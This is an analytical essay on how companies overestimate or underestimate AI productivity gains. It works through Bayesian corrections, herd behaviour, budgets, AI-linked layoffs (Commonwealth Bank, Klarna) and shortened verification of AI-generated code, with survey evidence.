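Suppose similar tools raise output by 2% on average, and their true gains vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A pilot shows a gain of 12%, with measurement noise that has a standard deviation of 4 points. The weight on the pilot's result, k, is then 9 / (9 + 16), or 0.36. The firm should expect a true gain of 2 + 0.36 × (12 − 2), or 5.6%. If the pilot relied on staff reports that overstate the gain by 3 points, the expected gain falls to 2 + 0.36 × (9 − 2), or about 4.5%.

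Both figures are below the 6% break-even point. A firm with 100 developers would expect to make $1.2 million a year if it believed the pilot's result. On the corrected figures, it should expect to lose about $80,000 a year without the bias and about $300,000 with it. The tool might still pay off, since the true gain is uncertain. The chance that the gain exceeds 6% is about 43% without the bias and 27% with it.

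The answer depends heavily on the prior, and nobody has a good one for corporate AI. HR Grapevine (2026) reports research by Gartner, a firm that advises companies on technology, in which one AI investment in five produced a measurable return and one in 50 delivered "transformational value". The prior in the example is more pessimistic, implying that only 9% of tools beat the break-even point. Raising the prior mean to 3.5% would bring that share to about one in five, which matches Gartner's figure if a measurable return is one that covers the investment's cost.

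| Assumptions about the pilot that showed 12% | Expected true gain | Compared with 6% break-even |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 5.6% | −0.4 points |
| Staff reports run 3 points high | 4.5% | −1.5 points |
| Prior mean of 3.5% | 6.6% | +0.6 points |
| Prior mean of 3.5%, reports run 3 points high | 5.5% | −0.5 points |
| Noise of 2 points instead of 4 | 8.9% | +2.9 points |
| Noise of 2 points, reports run 3 points high | 6.8% | +0.8 points |

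The formula is most useful for showing what a firm needs to find out. In this case, the firm would gain more from a less noisy pilot than from further debate about the prior. A larger pilot reduces the noise from differences between people, but not the bias.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026) is a blog post by a statistician who published a similar analysis a year after Smith and Winkler. Both analyses used hierarchical Bayesian methods, which estimate the typical gain across a group of projects and then pull each project's estimate towards it. A company that has run 30 AI projects could do this with its own results instead of borrowing a prior from a consultant.

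### What happens across a hundred projects

If the same firm considered a hundred such projects, all with unbiased estimates, and adopted every one with an estimated gain above 6%, it would adopt about 21. Their estimated gains would average 8.8% and their true gains 4.5%. About 15 of the 21 would fail to break even.

With the correction, the firm would require a pilot result above 13.1%. Only about one project in a hundred would pass, with an expected gain of 6.6%. This would avoid the losses, but the firm would miss eight of the nine projects truly worth adopting because its measurements are too poor to identify them. If better pilots halved the noise, about five projects would pass the corrected rule, with an average true gain of 7.1%.

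### Underestimates and the value of waiting

A firm can also underestimate a tool that is worth buying. Suppose the coding agent's true gain is 9%, but the firm's developers keep the tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, as many did in METR's second study. The trial shows a gain of 5%, less than the tool costs, so the firm doesn't buy it. With 100 developers, each year of delay costs the firm a net gain of 3% of $20 million, or $600,000.

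An underestimate can last longer than an overestimate because a firm that rejects a tool after a trial collects no further evidence and has little reason to revisit the trial. A firm that buys a disappointing tool can at least compare the tool's output with the bill.

Delay can still be sensible when a firm has to spend money that it can't get back. Suppose a tool needs $1 million of training and process changes and will stay useful for three years. After licence fees, it will bring in either $600,000 or $100,000 a year, with equal probability. Starting now has an expected profit of $50,000. If the firm could learn within a year which amount is right, it could wait and go ahead only if it is $600,000. The two remaining years would then bring a profit of $200,000, so waiting has an expected profit of $100,000, twice that of starting now.

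With set-up costs of $300,000, starting now becomes the better choice, worth $750,000 compared with $450,000 for waiting. The firm has much less to lose by starting, and waiting would mean giving up a year of benefits. Waiting is also useless if the firm learns nothing in the meantime, for example because every company is waiting for another's results.

An inflated estimate can make starting now look better than waiting. If the firm in the $1 million example wrongly believes that the good case has an 80% chance, it will value starting now at $500,000 and waiting at $160,000. It will then commit the whole sum a year before it could have had better information. So overestimates can speed up adoption even at firms that would eventually have bought the tool.

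### Copying other managers

Managers also look at what other companies do. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, argued that managers sometimes mimic each other's investments and ignore useful information of their own. This wastes money from society's point of view, but it can be rational for managers who are worried about their reputations. Managers who buy a useless tool along with everybody else can blame bad luck, an excuse they wouldn't have if they alone had refused a useful one.

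In their model, good managers tend to receive similar information, so agreeing with others makes a manager look competent. Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required this similarity, but Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment* that it does not, except in degenerate cases. Managers can therefore have reason to imitate each other in more situations than the original paper claimed.

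Imitation can make the optimizer's curse worse. Suppose ten firms test a tool whose true gain is 4.5%, and each firm's estimate has unbiased noise with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 10.7%, and the firm that gets it is the most likely to buy first and announce its success. If the other nine follow it and ignore their own lower results, all ten will have acted on the largest overestimate in the group. Averaging the ten results would have given a figure close to 4.5%. Imitation can also hold firms back when the best-known companies in an industry have decided against a tool.

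Executives may already face this pressure. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) quotes the head of an executive recruiting firm who has seen some companies replace 20% to 30% of their leadership for failing to "make the jump into AI". Recruiters profit from such replacements, and "some companies" could mean very few. But an executive who believes the recruiter's account has a personal reason to keep spending on AI, regardless of what the firm's own pilots found.

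### Budgets that grow after missed targets

In April 2026, the consulting firm Bain & Company finished surveying executives at 951 companies with revenue above $100 million (Carrier Management, 2026). Bain's *Your AI Budget Is Growing. Your Returns Aren't. Here's Why* reports that 37% of companies had aimed to cut costs by 11% to 20%, but nearly 40% of those that measured the outcome had saved 10% or less. Of the companies whose projects fell short, 90% planned to increase their budgets again, this time for AI agents.

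Bain's survey covered automation broadly, including older software that follows fixed rules, although PitchBook's *40% of executives thought AI could save up to 20%* presents the savings as coming from AI. Some of the disappointment therefore concerns technology that companies bought before generative AI. The 37% and the 40% are shares of different groups, and they don't show how far a typical company missed its target.

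Even so, the optimizer's curse predicts this pattern. In the example of a hundred projects, the firm received about half the gain it expected, even though its estimates were unbiased. Optimistic forecasts would produce the same pattern, and Bain's figures can't separate the two explanations.

It is more worrying that 44% of companies cited savings from earlier automation as a source of funding for generative AI and agents. Bain calls this "a circular bet with a structural leak" and advises finance chiefs to check what the last program returned and scale the next one to match. For example, if a firm spends $10 million on a program that should bring in $15 million, but achieves only 60% of that, as its last program did, it will bring in $9 million and lose $1 million. Bain's method is a cruder version of the correction described above because it relies on a single earlier result, which may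 have been unlucky.

Some of the forecasts left out the time people spend overseeing AI. Bain found that only 7% of companies were running fully autonomous agents, while 38% required human approval. A business case that assumed full automation would have counted savings from staff who are still needed to approve the agents' work.

Satisfaction is also a poor guide to returns. In an earlier survey, Bain & Company's *Executive Survey*, generative AI met or exceeded expectations in about 80% of cases at companies meaningfully adopting it, but only about 23% of all respondents said it had raised revenue or lowered costs. A company that renewed its tools because they met expectations would often have had no financial gain to report.

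Gartner published similar findings in October 2026. Gibson (2026) reports in *Three actions HR must take to realise growth from AI* that 97% of organizations could not achieve the cost savings they wanted through productivity alone, 38% were over budget on AI, and 85% planned to spend more the following year. TechSpot's *Gartner says only 3% of organizations are getting AI cost savings* (2026) makes a much stronger claim than the first figure supports, because the 97% would include a firm that wanted to save 20% and saved 10%, or one that reached its target by combining higher productivity with cheaper suppliers. Neither article gives the number of organizations behind these percentages. Both mention 297 human resources chiefs, but they answered a different question, about whether leaders agreed on where AI creates value, and 78% said leaders did not.

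CV Viverito, the Gartner analyst who presented the figures, concluded that organizations "will not generate cost savings from AI at this point" and should use it for work that was impossible before. That may be good advice, but it also gives disappointed buyers a new reason to keep spending, and gains from new work are harder to check than cost savings. In Gartner's survey of 1,865 employees, only 21% of the time freed by AI went into more innovative work.

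In Britain, The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* reached a compatible conclusion the same month, based on existing research and expert interviews. It found that gains shrink at each step from task to job, team to organization, and organization to economy. Developers with AI coding tools produced more than three times as much code but released only 30% more software. At the firm with 100 developers, a tripling of output would seem to be worth $40 million a year, and a 30% increase only $6 million. A $10 million AI budget would therefore appear to produce a net gain of $30 million by the first estimate but a net loss of $4 million by the second.

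The institute also reports that only 46% of organizations have got beyond pilots, but it estimates that Britain could add 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points a year to productivity growth if firms closed the gap between what AI could do for them and what it does now. If that is right, excessive caution would be expensive too. Bytes Technology Group, the British technology company that commissioned the research, has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

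### Costs that companies underestimated

Companies have also been getting the cost side of the adoption rule wrong. The accounting firm EY surveyed 100 British chief executives about AI in 2026. Half ranked AI tools among their top three sources of productivity gains over the past year, according to *Half of UK CEOs rank AI as a top productivity driver* (Shrini, 2026), an AI-written article from a consultancy that sells help with measuring returns. Only 14% could see the full cost of the tools in real time, and 32% reported significant gaps in their ability to judge the return.

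The 14% sounds worse than it is, because few companies know any of their costs in full and in real time. *EY-Parthenon CEO Outlook* (Neely, 2026) reports that among all 1,200 chief executives in EY's worldwide survey, 16% had detailed, real-time visibility of costs and high confidence in the return. Another 56% had reliable visibility of most costs and reasonable confidence, and the remaining 28% had neither level of visibility and confidence. Gartner found that about 11% of organizations did not know at all what their function had spent on AI in 2025.

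Vendors usually charge a fixed monthly price per person for a chatbot licence, but they bill agents and automated workflows by use, often by the token, a small piece of text. Testing a usage-billed system on a few hundred documents is therefore a poor guide to the bill for processing all of them, and the bill keeps growing as a successful rollout increases use.

Uber used up its entire 2026 AI budget in about four months, roughly three times as fast as planned. About 5,000 of its engineers were using Anthropic's Claude Code, according to TechRadar's *The cost of being half-hearted in AI*, an opinion piece by the head of a technology consultancy. Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, said on a podcast that the spending was becoming "harder to justify".

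Claude Code may still have made Uber's engineers more productive, and heavy use might even mean that they found it valuable. But a tool that breaks even at a 6% gain needs an 18% gain if it costs three times as much, and a company that had only weak evidence of a gain can't tell whether it has passed the new threshold. Uber had also encouraged AI use with internal leaderboards that ranked teams by how much they used it, but later capped usage.

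Amazon also had a leaderboard, which PitchBook reports the company shut down after discovering that employees were running unnecessary autonomous bots to climb the rankings. Before a company rewards AI use, heavy use is at least weak evidence that people find a tool helpful. Once employees compete on it, some of the activity serves only to raise their rank, and the company pays for those tokens too. A manager who took the rising figures as a sign of rising productivity would have increased the budget on the basis of misleading data.

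### Error, patience or fear of rivals

A firm can miss its target and still make money, so the 90% in Bain's survey does not prove that companies are ignoring the evidence. If a project aimed for 15%, achieved 8% and broke even at 6%, spending more on it may be right. The tools have also improved quickly, so a poor result from last year's software is only a partial guide to this year's. Some of the larger budgets may simply reflect higher bills for the same work.

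Executives tend to give patience as the explanation. In PwC's *29th CEO Survey*, 74% of chief executives saw little or no change in revenue from AI, and 60% saw little or no change in costs. PwC says they doubt how quickly AI will deliver, not whether it matters. A productivity J-curve would justify their patience, but executives have been wrong about the timing before. Business Today's *Seven in ten CEOs say AI is already changing their core business* (2026) describes an IBM survey of 2,000 chief executives, of whom 10% said that advanced AI was primarily driving growth. Two years earlier, 49% had expected generative AI to be their main source of growth by 2026. The two questions are worded somewhat differently, but hardly enough to explain a 39-point gap.

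When a company keeps spending on AI after a disappointing result, its budget can look the same whether it is being patient or making an error. The difference is whether it revises its forecast. A patient company that expected a 12% gain and measured 4% would lower its forecast or move it to a later date, and could still decide to continue. Bain argues that many companies instead sized their next investment by the savings they had expected from the last one. If Bain is right, those companies are making an error, even if they believe they are being patient.

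Fear of losing business to rivals could justify buying an AI tool that costs more than it saves. Suppose a tool costs a firm $1 million a year and saves it $800,000, but the firm will lose $500,000 in profit to rivals if they adopt the tool and it does not. The firm should then buy the tool, because losing $200,000 is better than losing $500,000. In Metro Atlanta CEO's *Survey* (2026), 41% of corporate growth leaders feared that AI was helping new competitors enter their markets, and 34% feared that it threatened some of their existing business. Gartner (2026) found that displacement by competitors using AI and miscalculating an AI strategy both entered the top five emerging risks for companies in the third quarter.

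Fear of losing business to rivals, however, justifies investing in an AI tool only if the tool is worth more to those rivals than it costs them. If they also pay $1 million to save $800,000, they have no net savings to pass on as lower prices. A firm that overestimates what AI does for its own staff will probably overestimate what it does for competitors, so the same inflated figure makes investing look profitable and not investing look dangerous. The fear is better founded when rivals have an advantage the firm lacks, such as cleaner data or redesigned processes.

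Many companies have responded to weak results. EY (2026) found in July that most senior leaders in its American survey were reconsidering their approach because of token costs. Forrester, cited by TechRadar, found that enterprises were deferring about 25% of their planned AI spending to 2027. PitchBook counted 186 questions about AI on earnings calls and classed 90% as probing, with financial returns now the main subject. Peck reports that banks are instead holding back because they worry about hacks and about liability if an agent buys something a customer didn't want.

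These reports can be true even with 85% and 90% of companies planning to spend more. A company that had planned to double its AI budget but now defers a quarter of the planned total will still spend 50% more than last year. It may also be spending less on tools that staff barely use and more on coding agents. Total budgets are therefore weak evidence of whether companies are correcting their estimates.

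Companies that fear falling behind on AI can partly test that fear against results at other companies. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, found that revenue per worker and profit margins had been flat at large American companies outside the seven biggest technology firms, according to Peck. Slok concluded that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" at those companies. That goes too far, because competition can force companies to pass real gains on to customers as lower prices, and a few firms may have pulled ahead without moving the average much. But a company buying AI mainly to keep up should be able to name the competitor it is worried about and check whether that competitor has cut its prices or won more customers.

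## Job cuts and hiring decided on expected gains

A company that overestimates an AI tool can cancel the subscription. But if it has already dismissed the people it expected the tool to replace, it must recruit and train new ones and will be short of staff until they are ready. Some companies nevertheless cut jobs before measuring any productivity gains.

Take a support center with 200 staff. In a pilot, an AI agent resolves 40% of customers' questions, so the firm expects it to absorb 40% of the work and cuts 80 posts. But the agent mostly resolves easy questions, which take a person half as long as the others. Those questions make up only 25% of the work:

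(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1) = 0.25

The remaining work needs 150 people and the firm has 120, so it is 30 short. The pilot's figure was accurate for questions, but the firm needed a figure for hours.

Layoffs may also slow down the people who stay. Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, compared reviews from 2021 to 2025 with layoff records and found that satisfaction stayed lower for more than two years after a layoff. Unhappy staff aren't necessarily less productive, but if the 120 who remain each did 5% less work, the shortage would grow from 30 to 36.

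A more cautious firm could cut 50 posts first and see how much of the work the agent handles. If the agent does handle 40%, the firm could shed the other 30 posts within a year by not replacing people who leave, given staff turnover of 20% a year. The table compares the two plans, assuming that a post costs $60,000 a year, severance costs $15,000 and a replacement costs $20,000 to recruit and train. It also assumes that the firm takes six months to fill 30 posts and meanwhile covers the work with overtime at one and a half times normal pay.

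| Cost of reaching the right number of staff | AI absorbs 40% | AI absorbs 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Cut 80 posts now | $1.2 million | $2.25 million |
| Cut 50 now and wait | $1.65 million | $0.75 million |

The larger cut saves $450,000 if the firm's estimate is right and costs an extra $1.5 million if it is wrong, so it is the better bet only if the firm is at least 77% sure of the 40% figure. The table leaves out customers who give up during the shortage and the recruitment costs that the cautious firm avoids by not replacing people who leave. Counting either would strengthen the case for the smaller cut. Waiting is less attractive where few people leave voluntarily, because the firm would pay surplus staff for longer.

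### So-so automation

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call automation "so-so" when it is just good enough for firms to replace workers with it, but hardly more productive than those workers. All automation takes tasks away from people. When it is much cheaper than the workers it replaces, firms can lower their prices, sell more and hire people for the tasks that machines still can't do, which makes up for some of the lost jobs. So-so automation can displace just as many people, but it saves firms too little money to lead to much of this hiring.

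If the AI agent in the example costs $2.8 million a year to run, the firm expects to save 80 salaries, worth $4.8 million, for a net gain of $2 million, or 17% of its original payroll. In fact, it can cut only 50 jobs, so the net gain is $200,000, or less than 2% of payroll. After those 50 people lose their jobs, a 7% rise in the vendor's price would eliminate nearly all of that gain.

Inflated estimates make this outcome more likely because they mostly change decisions about mediocre tools. A firm would buy an excellent tool anyway, and it may reject a very poor one even when the estimate is exaggerated. The additional automation therefore comes mainly from tools that save little or lose money. Underestimates do the opposite harm by keeping people on work that AI could do much more cheaply.

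### How many jobs executives have cut or expect to cut

US companies cited AI for roughly 55,000 job cuts in the first 11 months of 2025, according to Fortune (2025). *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) puts the figure for 2026 at more than 100,000. These counts depend on the reasons companies chose to give, and they leave out jobs that companies stopped filling.

*AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports a Gartner survey of 350 executives, 80% of whom said their companies had reduced their workforce. Companies that had made cuts were no more likely to report higher returns than those that hadn't. This is some evidence against the idea that companies profit from AI by cutting jobs, but only about 70 companies had made no cuts. If a third of all the companies had high returns, the two groups could differ by 12 percentage points by chance alone.

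Chief executives described much more modest plans to the consulting firm KPMG. Axios' *More CEOs envision hiring than firing due to AI, CEO survey finds* (2026) reports that 9% of those at large US companies planned to reduce their workforce in 2026 because of AI investments, while 55% expected AI to increase their hiring.

The financial executives surveyed by Baslandze and colleagues also expected small effects. Weighted to represent the US economy, their answers imply that AI will reduce employment by less than 0.4% in 2026, or about 502,000 jobs (95% interval about 262,000 to 741,000). Finance and high-skill services account for three-quarters of the expected losses. Half the executives said AI would not replace any roles, while 44% named some that it would. In *AI, productivity, and work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues describe the near-term outlook as "reallocation, not mass layoffs",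 with fewer routine clerical jobs and more skilled technical ones.

Large firms in this survey expected AI to cut their headcount by 0.7% in 2026, after practically no effect in 2025, so they were planning around gains they had not yet seen. But they expected AI to raise output per worker by about 3%, more than four times the cut. Even if the true gain were only a third of that, it would make up for the lost staff. The average large firm therefore has a wide margin for error, and the risk is greatest at firms that plan much deeper cuts.

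Yotzov and colleagues found a similar contrast between past and future in their survey of four countries. More than 90% of executives said AI had not affected employment at their firms over the previous three years. Over the next three, they expected it to reduce employment by 0.7%, equivalent to about 1.75 million jobs, and 8% expected a cut of more than 5%. American executives expected a fall of 1.2% over the three years, which is consistent with the other survey's figure of nearly 0.4% for a single year. The Atlanta Fed helped run both surveys, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated studies. American employees expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

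Early in 2025, British executives expected AI to cut employment by 0.8% over three years. By the winter they expected 1.4%, though the effect they had seen so far was about 0.14%. Firms that expected a reduction thought about two-thirds of it would come from hiring fewer people. Cutting hiring too far is easier to correct than laying off too many people, because a firm that runs short can start hiring again. It is also harder to notice, because companies don't announce the jobs they decide not to advertise.

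### An experiment with German tax firms

These surveys show that executives expect both productivity gains and job cuts, but they don't show whether a higher estimate of what AI can do leads a firm to cut more jobs. In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) tested this with tax advisors in Germany. They asked employers how much of the work in four occupations could be automated, then showed expert estimates to a randomly chosen majority of them. The experts estimated that 100% of tax clerks' core tasks could be automated. Most employers had guessed lower, and those who saw the expert estimates raised their own.

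These employers then expected higher revenue and profit than the comparison group did, but they did not change their plans to hire or dismiss people. Brüll and colleagues also found no difference in the firms' actual job advertisements.

This is the best causal evidence on the question, and it counts against the idea that inflated estimates lead directly to layoffs. But German tax firms had good reasons to keep their staff. Clerks were hard to find, and a national fee schedule largely fixed prices, so a firm with faster clerks could profit by taking on more clients. A support center can't create more customer questions. If AI leaves its staff with spare time, cutting posts may be the only way to profit from it, so an inflated estimate is more dangerous there.

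### What the link between AI spending and layoffs shows

Mark Ma, who studies how technology changes business, argues in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that layoffs can destroy the gains companies expect from AI. He and his colleagues studied hundreds of AI investments and layoffs that US public companies announced over five years, comparing them with financial reports and millions of Glassdoor reviews.

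Announcements of AI investment and of AI-related job cuts became more frequent at the same time. Some companies laid people off before they spent heavily on AI, to free up money for it. These layoffs are the clearest sign in the study that companies act on expected gains, because the companies could not yet have measured the benefit of an investment they hadn't made.

The correlation is weaker evidence. Companies have talked more about AI every year since ChatGPT appeared, so they would probably mention it more often in both kinds of announcement even if one did not lead to the other. The evidence would be stronger if companies that invested in AI later cut more jobs than similar companies that had not yet invested.

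Ma also found that Glassdoor comments about AI were much more negative than reviews in general, and that companies whose employees felt better about AI tended to be more productive. He concludes that hostility to AI lowers productivity. That may be true, but a thriving company can also afford better tools and has less reason to threaten anyone's job, so its staff may like AI because the company is doing well. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) also points out that people who post reviews are not typical employees. It describes an analysis of two and a half years of reviews of S&P 500 companies, which found 4,278 that discussed AI, or fewer than nine per company.

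Share prices hardly moved, on average, when companies announced AI-related layoffs, which is evidence against the belief that investors reliably reward such cuts. It doesn't show whether the cuts worked, because investors may have already expected them, or may have seen them as good news about costs and bad news about sales. Individual reactions varied a lot. *Another Company Trades AI Layoffs For Stock Price* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that shares in the online marketplace Groupon rose 10% in May after it cut 400 of its about 1,700 jobs, citing AI. McIntyre calls this a pattern, but cases where shares jump are also the most memorable, and Groupon raised its earnings forecast at the same time.

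To find out whether layoffs reduce the benefit of AI, researchers would need to compare companies that adopted similar tools but differed in whether they cut jobs. A firm with several call centers could run its own test by introducing the tool everywhere and randomly choosing which centers cut staff first.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*. But the Finance Sector Union, which represents the employees, said in *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's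 workplace tribunal.

The bank reversed the decision in August. In a statement quoted in HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*, it admitted that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles "were not redundant". It apologized and let the 45 people choose whether to stay, move to another role or leave with a payment.

The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. If customers used to make 50,000 calls a week and now make 55,000, a bot that handles 2,000 of them still leaves 53,000 for staff to answer. The bot would be saving work, but the bank would need more staff than before. According to the union, managers admitted they had not properly considered that the increase would last for months. The bank may therefore have estimated the bot's effect correctly but underestimated future demand.

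Even the bank's own figure seems too small to justify cutting 45 jobs. Spread across 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine calls each per working day. If a typical employee answered 40 a day, ten people could have handled them all. Anyone reviewing the plan could have done this calculation in a minute, though the bank may have had other reasons for choosing 45, or the calls may have been unusually long.

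The bank reversed its decision within weeks, while it could still offer people their jobs back. It also had a union that could challenge its numbers with reports from the staff who answered the phones. Without a union, the bank might have found its mistake only after the people whose jobs it cut had left.

### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, made the best-known claim about AI in customer service. Klarna (2024) announced in February that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It said customers were as satisfied as with human agents and got answers in under two minutes instead of 11. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

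Finextra reports that Klarna's workforce had also fallen from 5,000 to 3,800 in a year because the company did not replace people who left, and that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, wanted to reduce it to 2,000. This decline was mostly separate from the assistant's work, because Klarna outsources customer service (Fortune, 2024). The 700 agents were therefore largely other companies' employees, and the assistant's results couldn't show how many employees Klarna itself needed.

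In 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna started recruiting people to answer customers remotely, on flexible terms that he compared to driving for Uber. He objected to the many headlines that treated this as proof the AI had failed, saying that the company was giving AI more customer service work, according to OODA Loop's *Klarna CEO*. Customer Experience Dive reports that AI now answers easy questions and human help is a "VIP experience".

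Klarna's later figures support his account. By November 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million (CXM, 2025). Klarna seems to have been roughly right about how much work AI could take on, but it misjudged the quality of the service. An average satisfaction score can hide poor answers to customers with difficult problems if most chats are easy and the assistant handles them well.

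Klarna has also kept growing with a smaller workforce so far. Klarna (2026) reported that second-quarter revenue rose 27% from a year earlier and that adjusted operating income more than tripled to $91 million, though this doesn't show that AI caused the growth. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) describes Klarna as part of an "AI boomerang", along with Ford, which recruited experienced engineers after relying on automated systems. The label is misleading for Klarna because its total headcount is still falling.

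In February 2026, Siemiatkowski expected Klarna's workforce to shrink from 3,000 to fewer than 2,000 by 2030 without layoffs, according to Fortune (2026). About 20% of employees leave each year. If Klarna replaced none of them, it would fall below 2,000 in two years, so it could replace about half and still meet the 2030 target. An overestimate of AI's productivity gains would therefore be much easier to correct than it was for the support center that dismissed 80 people at once.

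### When AI is only the excuse

Some executives who blame AI for job cuts may be using it as an excuse rather than misjudging its gains. One told The Wall Street Journal that AI had provided "air cover" for cuts that were coming anyway, according to Gies College of Business (2026). Efficiency is a more appealing explanation to investors than weak sales or overhiring during the pandemic. A company that sells AI has a further reason to credit it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) cites a 2025 CNBC report in which the chief executive of Salesforce, which sells AI agents for customer service, confirmed 4,000 layoffs "because I need less heads".

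*Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) found that, among 129 firms whose revenue had fallen in the past quarter and which expected a further fall, 41.9% thought AI would reduce their entry-level hiring. The share was 28.5% among 948 firms with neither sustained growth nor sustained decline. AI is unlikely to be much better at junior work in shrinking firms, so some of them are probably attributing to AI cuts that falling revenue would have caused anyway. But a firm short of money also has more reason to use AI to save on staff, and in that case AI would be part of the real explanation.

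Fortune (2026) reports that other chief executives link layoffs to AI because they expect doing so to push the remaining employees to adopt it. Hans De Witte, a work psychologist, calls the belief that frightened employees work harder "dangerous". If he is right, these executives have misjudged their staff, even if they have judged AI accurately.

The number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI is therefore a poor measure of how many were based on a mistaken estimate. The Commonwealth Bank case is stronger evidence, because the bank named the tool, said how much work the tool had taken over, and later admitted that its own assessment was wrong.

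A false explanation can also mislead other companies. If a firm cuts a quarter of its staff because sales are weak but attributes the cut to AI, a competitor may conclude that AI can do a quarter of the work and cut its own staff too. Before copying the cut, the competitor should find out which tasks the AI had taken over, how many hours those tasks took and whether the firm's sales were already falling.

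## Pressure to deploy AI systems with less checking

A company that cuts too many staff soon notices work piling up. One that checks its AI systems too little may notice nothing until a system fails. Verification is the testing, reviewing and monitoring that establish whether people can rely on an AI system's output or behavior. An overestimate of AI's productivity gains could lead a firm to do less of it, in four steps:

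1. The firm overestimates what a system will earn, so each month without it seems to cost more.
2. Testing takes time, so managers come to see it as lost profit and shorten it.
3. The estimate leaves out the time staff need to check the system's output, so nobody budgets for it.
4. Job cuts based on the same estimate remove people who could have done the checking, while usage targets such as Amazon's leaderboard reward volume.

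There is direct evidence that people can overestimate AI's benefits, that checking takes a lot of time, and that many developers skip some of it. The claim that overestimates cause developers to skip checks is an inference, because nobody seems to have followed the whole process at one company.

### The cost of a month's delay

Suppose a firm believes that delaying a new system by a month would cost it $1 million, when the true cost is $0.3 million. A month of testing would avoid $0.6 million of expected harm, for instance by removing a 6% chance of a $10 million failure. The firm calculates that testing would lose it $0.4 million, so it launches immediately, even though testing would have left it $0.3 million better off.

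The overestimate changes the decision only because the expected harm is between the true cost of delay and what the firm believes delay costs. The firm would test anyway if the expected harm were $2 million, and would be right to launch immediately if it were $0.2 million. Underestimates cause the opposite mistake. A firm that put the cost of delay at $0.1 million would delay the launch by a month to avoid that $0.2 million of harm, and lose $0.1 million overall.

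A firm can also test for part of the month. Suppose four successive weeks of testing would avoid $300,000, $150,000, $100,000 and $50,000 of harm, and each week of delay actually costs $75,000. The firm should test for three weeks. If it believes that a week of delay costs $250,000, it will stop after one. It would then be $100,000 worse off than if it had tested for three weeks, compared with $325,000 worse off if it had not tested at all. Inflated estimates may therefore shorten testing more often than they eliminate it.

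Firms can also have good reasons to hurry that are unrelated to productivity. In November 2026, banks and the US National Security Agency blamed outages on rushed fixes for security flaws that AI had found, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) also describes technical teams scrambling to fix such flaws and sometimes causing failures. Waiting would have left known flaws open to attackers, so hurrying may have been reasonable even though some fixes went wrong.

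### How often people check AI output

For its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), Sonar surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025, all of whom had used AI at work. 48% completely agreed that they always check AI-generated or AI-assisted code before committing it (saving it to the project's history), 27% somewhat agreed, and 14% disagreed. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, concludes that only 48% always check, but those who somewhat agreed may usually do so. Automated tests or a colleague may also catch mistakes after the code is committed. However, people tend to overstate their good habits.

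Effort is a likelier explanation for most of the skipped checks than overconfidence in the code. In the same survey, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, so at least 48% of respondents neither fully trusted the code nor completely agreed that they always checked it. The work of reviewing, testing and correcting AI output was moderate or substantial according to 59%, and 38% said AI code was harder to review than a colleague's, compared with 27% who found it easier.

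If AI saves a developer six hours of coding a week but adds four hours of checking, the real saving is two hours. If a manager counts only the six hours and assigns six hours of new work, the developer has 44 hours of work to do in a 40-hour week. The developer can work late, miss a deadline or skip checks, and the manager is least likely to notice skipped checks. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* mentions studies suggesting that AI has increased the pressure to work faster in some workplaces. It also reports that heavier AI use is associated with more changes that developers have to reverse after release. But neither finding shows that managers had overestimated the time saved.

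A survey by Undo, which sells debugging software, found that 35% of AI-generated code went live before engineering teams fully understood it. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Undo questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies in July and August 2026. Of these leaders, 79% said their release cycles were no faster than before AI, which is not what one would expect if their companies were cutting checks to launch sooner. Their engineers spent an average of 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code. Some of the checking may have moved to a later stage, when mistakes are harder to fix. Engineers also spent a lot of time debugging before AI, so these hours don't show how much debugging AI caused.

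A survey for CloudBees, which sells software for managing code releases, seems to show a large gap between confidence and results. CloudBees reports that 92% of enterprise technology leaders were confident that AI-generated code was ready for production (live use), while 81% had seen more production problems because of it. The two shares add up to 173%, so at least 73% must have said both.

Both answers could still be correct. CloudBees' *81% of Enterprise Technology Leaders Report Production Failures from AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that 67% of the 213 leaders had also seen a significant increase in the volume of code. If a company releases twice as many changes and the share that cause problems stays at 2%, it will have twice as many problems even though its code is no worse. That share would be a better test of the leaders' confidence. The press release's headline also describes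 an increase in "production issues" as "production failures", which sounds more serious.

In the same survey, just over half of the leaders said that testing, security scanning and deployment costs had risen along with the amount of code. Yet 36% of organizations, including some that tracked their AI spending, did not measure the return on it, so they can't have subtracted the cost of checking from that return.

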